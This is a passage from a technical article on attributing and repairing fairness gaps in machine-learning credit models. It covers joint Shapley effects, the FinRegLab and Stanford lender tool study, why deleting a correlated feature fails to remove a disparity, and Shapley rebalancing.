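Joint effects can also reveal redundant features. When the copy of income is included and features are removed conditionally, income and its copy each have an effect of 0.26 alone, and their joint effect is −0.26 because the second column repeats the first. Payment history has a joint effect of 0.04 with each of them, and the three-way effect of −0.04 keeps that small gain from being counted twice. All the effects add up to 0.3. An analyst who saw only the Shapley shares (0.137 for income, 0.027 for payment history and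 0.137 for the copy) could not tell whether income and its copy were duplicates or separate causes of equal size.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2023) similarly use fairness influence functions to assign parts of a fairness gap to combinations of features as well as to single features. They compute these parts by decomposing the variance of the decisions, so the values generally differ from the joint effects calculated above.

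The main drawback is the length of the list. Four features have 15 possible effects and ten have 1,023, most of them too small to estimate reliably. An analyst can limit the report to single features and pairs, but then has to show the rest as a remainder. For the four census features, the full list would be short enough to print, and it would show whether marital status narrows the gap on its own or only together with age or hours.

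## Do the shares help to repair a model? A test with lenders

Lenders traditionally respond to a disparity by finding the features that contribute most to it, then checking what happens if they drop or modify them, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, worked with Stanford researchers to test this approach on machine-learning models. They found that some tools could reliably identify features tied to a disparity, but that dropping those features made the models less accurate and not much fairer.

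Lenders had a legal reason to look for such repairs. Under US fair-lending rules in 2023, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, even if it met a legitimate business need, when a less harmful practice could reasonably meet the same need.

### The models and the companies

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 credit-card applicants. The models predicted whether a person would default within two years. The team compared Black and Hispanic applicants, treated as one group, with non-Hispanic white applicants. The records did not include race, so the team estimated it from names and locations.

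The participants were seven technology companies that offer tools for managing such models, not lenders themselves. The research team added open-source tools, including SHAP. Six companies listed the ten features that contributed most to the disparity in each model, and five proposed fairer models.

The main measure was the approval ratio, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio: the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. The other was the standardised mean difference, the gap in average predicted risk divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. The companies gave the most complete answers for two of the models:

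| Model | Inputs | AUC | Approval ratio | Standardised mean difference | Gap in wrongly predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The last column is the gap in false-positive rates. If repayment is the positive class, as in the hand-worked loan example, the same numbers are TPR gaps. The XGBoost model would approve repaying minority borrowers at a rate 16 percentage points lower than repaying majority borrowers. The team did not ask the companies to explain or reduce this gap. These figures cover only people with a known outcome, and 45% of the training records had none because a lender had rejected the application.

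### Did the tools name the right features?

Six of the responses used SHAP. Two averaged each feature's SHAP values within each group and subtracted one average from the other. This is the shortcut described earlier for the 2020 fairness Shapley values, applied to all applicants instead of actual positives. One of these two responses applied SHAP to the predicted risks. The other applied it to the decisions after a threshold, so it divided the difference in approval rates among the features. The remaining four responses combined a feature's importance to the model with its connection to race.

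In the first check, the team resampled the applicants until a named feature had about the same distribution in both groups, then measured the approval ratio again. They compared the improvement with the result for features chosen at random:

| Average rise in approval ratio | One named feature | One random feature | Three named features | Three random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
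| XGBoost | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

With one feature at a time, the SHAP-based responses beat the random choice in 98% of cases on average, while three responses that ignored how much the model relied on a feature did so in only 19%.

Resampling also changes every feature correlated with the named one. People with a bankruptcy on record tend to have missed payments, so equalizing bankruptcy rates also makes payment histories more similar. The test therefore shows that a named feature belongs to an important cluster, but gives little evidence about that feature on its own.

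A second check changed only the ten named features, in the direction expected to help minority applicants. For the logistic regression, the average approval ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.84 when the lender approved everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. For XGBoost it fell from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4% of the responses improved the ratio. Blattner and colleagues point out that in a model like XGBoost, raising a feature can lower one applicant's predicted risk and raise another's, so no single direction of change helps everyone.

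The tools also produced different lists of important features. Any two SHAP-based responses shared an average of 5.5 of their ten features for the simple models, but only 2.1 for the complex ones. Grouping similar columns, such as different measures of loan balance, raised these figures to 6.7 and 3.6, so some of the differences were between similar columns.

### Dropping features and automated search

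Two companies proposed dropping the features most related to the disparity and retraining. Another proposed giving some training records more weight than others, which changed almost nothing. The remaining three methods automated the search:

- The research team's own method trained the model to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the mean difference between the groups. Varying the weight produced a range of models.
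- A second method combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which another model looks for disparities during training and feeds the result back.
- A third tried many combinations of features and training settings without using race, leaving a separate team to choose a model by its accuracy and fairness.

For the XGBoost model, the better of the two proposals to drop features reduced the disparity but also greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without reducing the disparity. The automated methods raised the approval ratio by about 10 percentage points while lowering the AUC by about 2.5 points.

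The original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants at a risk threshold of 20%. The fairest models from the three automated methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and majority approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points, respectively. Part of the 20-point gain may reflect leniency, since the approval ratio tends to rise when a lender approves more people from both groups. Leniency cannot explain the 11-point gain, because majority approvals stayed the same.

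The change in the TPR gap is less clear. The original models wrongly rejected about 20% of minority applicants, but the white paper reports that one method lowered that rate by 23 percentage points. This is impossible if both figures use the same definition.

The team also tested the companies' proposals on new data that included more applicants from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. The difference in default rates between the groups was 15 percentage points in the new data, compared with 9 in the original test data. All the models became less accurate and less fair, but the automated repairs kept their advantage. When the companies searched again on the new data without information about race, reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by another one or two points.

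Dropping features did not always give poor results. Some of the changes to the logistic regression improved accuracy, and a few reduced the disparity. However, the team used an automatic selection procedure to replace the dropped columns with others from the full set of 652, so this was not a test of dropping alone. One company also substantially improved its own model's approval ratio by dropping features, but that model was less accurate to begin with, and the improvement disappeared when the team measured the mean difference instead.

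In a workshop paper under the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had already concluded that the usual link between finding the drivers of a disparity and fixing it may be weaker for machine-learning models. Two proposals to drop features are little evidence for that conclusion. The companies are anonymous, and the white paper does not match each proposal with the results of the earlier checks, so a reader cannot tell whether the dropped features came from a good tool or a bad one. The credit bureau had also required the team to hide many feature names, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to decide what to drop. Still, there are good theoretical reasons to expect dropping features to fail even when the tool is right.

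### Why a correct share can mislead about removal

Suppose a lender's file contains three features. Credit limit and account age are interchangeable: each carries the same information about applicants, including the same information about their group. The third feature is missed payments. The lender trains a model on every subset and measures the TPR gap:

| Features used in training | TPR gap |
|---|---|
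| None | 0 |
| Credit limit, account age, or both | 0.12 |
| Missed payments | 0.04 |
| Missed payments with one or both of the others | 0.16 |

The lender's current model was trained on all three features but happens to read only credit limit and missed payments. The next table compares the Shapley shares with the actual effect of deleting a column and retraining:

| Feature | Share, marginal removal | Share, retraining | Fall in gap after deleting the column |
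|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Account age | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Credit limit has the largest share under marginal removal, and that share is correct, because this model's use of credit limit produces 0.12 of the gap. But if the lender deletes the column and retrains, the new model uses account age instead, and the gap is still 0.16. Missed payments is the only feature whose deletion alone reduces the gap, and it has a smaller share than credit limit under either form of removal. To remove the other 0.12, the lender would have to delete both credit limit and account age.

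Retraining on every subset accounts for the substitution, but the resulting shares still don't predict the effect of deleting a feature. The share of credit limit is a weighted average of what it adds to four subsets. It adds 0.12 to each of the two without account age and nothing to the two with it. As with marital status in the census data, the effect of deletion depends only on what the feature adds when it joins last. That step has a weight of 1/3 here, but only 1/652 for the XGBoost credit model.

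The example also shows that a feature can pass the resampling check even if deleting it doesn't repair the model. If the lender resamples applicants until credit limits are equally distributed across the groups, account age becomes equally distributed too, and the 0.12 disappears. Deleting credit limit leaves account age unequally distributed. FinRegLab similarly warns against treating one feature in a correlated cluster as the only driver of a model's behaviour.

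Accuracy probably falls because real columns overlap without being identical. Suppose fifty columns all reflect how long a person has had access to credit, and each also contains some other detail about their finances. Deleting ten of them removes details that helped to predict default. The other forty still show how long the person has had access to credit, so a disparity that comes from this common factor remains.

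A lender can avoid the problem by measuring the effect of deletion directly. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) does this for a measure based on prediction errors. The analyst refits the model without one feature, recalculates the fairness score and tests whether a significant disparity remains. Testing every feature of the XGBoost credit model this way would take 652 refits. That would still miss interchangeable pairs, and testing every pair would take another 212,226 refits. Deleting whole families of related columns seems more practical, and the shares could help to choose the families. Blattner and colleagues see promise in explaining groups of features, but did not test whether removing a group works better than removing single columns.

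### Using attributions inside an optimiser

Attributions can also guide a repair without anyone deleting a column. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, developed one such method at Discover Financial Services, a US credit card company. They call it Shapley rebalancing. It starts from the fact that a person's score is the average score plus the Shapley values of that person's features, then gives each feature an adjustable multiplier:

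$$f_\theta(x) = c + \sum_i (1-\theta_i)\,\phi_i(x)$$

Here φᵢ(x) is feature i's Shapley value for person x under marginal removal, and c is an adjustable constant. Setting θᵢ to 0 leaves the feature's contribution unchanged, and setting it to 1 removes the contribution. An optimiser chooses all the θs together to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \omega \times \text{disparity between groups}$$

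A larger ω gives more weight to fairness. The adjusted model does not need an applicant's group as an input, and the original model is never retrained. In the example above, account age could not replace credit limit, because the model has not learned to use account age.

Franks and Miroshnikov compared Shapley rebalancing with four other repairs. One, tree rebalancing, adjusts forty combinations of the model's decision trees instead of one multiplier per feature. Another, optimal transport projection, trains a new model to reproduce scores equalised between the groups. On the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive feature, these two gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, and Shapley rebalancing came fourth. On COMPAS, which has only five features, all five methods performed about equally well.

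The ranking was different for a bank's marketing data, where only 2,261 of the 41,188 people belonged to the protected age group. Tree rebalancing did worst, apparently because it fitted noise in the true outcomes. Both rebalancing methods improved when they were optimised to stay close to the original model's predictions instead of the true outcomes, and they then performed nearly as well as optimal transport projection.

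These results suggest that one multiplier per feature is often too restrictive, just as dropping a few columns was in the lending study. But they don't show how well the method would reduce a TPR gap, because the experiments targeted differences in the overall distribution of scores. Franks and Miroshnikov say the framework can be adapted to equal opportunity.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) gives some idea of how an automated repair changes a model. After training with a demographic parity constraint, contributions to predictions were generally spread over more features than before. Redundant interactions between features mostly remained, probably because they had little effect on fairness. A repair of this kind makes many small adjustments, so a list of ten features could hardly describe it.

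Attributions can also be used in training to keep one disparity from masking another. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) proposes a training method for medical image classifiers that penalises group differences in the features' contributions as well as in the output. The method compares people with the same true label, so for actual positives it addresses the same kind of cancellation as in the simulated credit model, where a purchase score and under-reported job history offset each other. A penalty on the output gap alone would have left both errors in place. For a lender, however, the extra penalty could discard useful information, because a feature may differ between groups for reasons that predict repayment, and the penalty would push its contributions to match.
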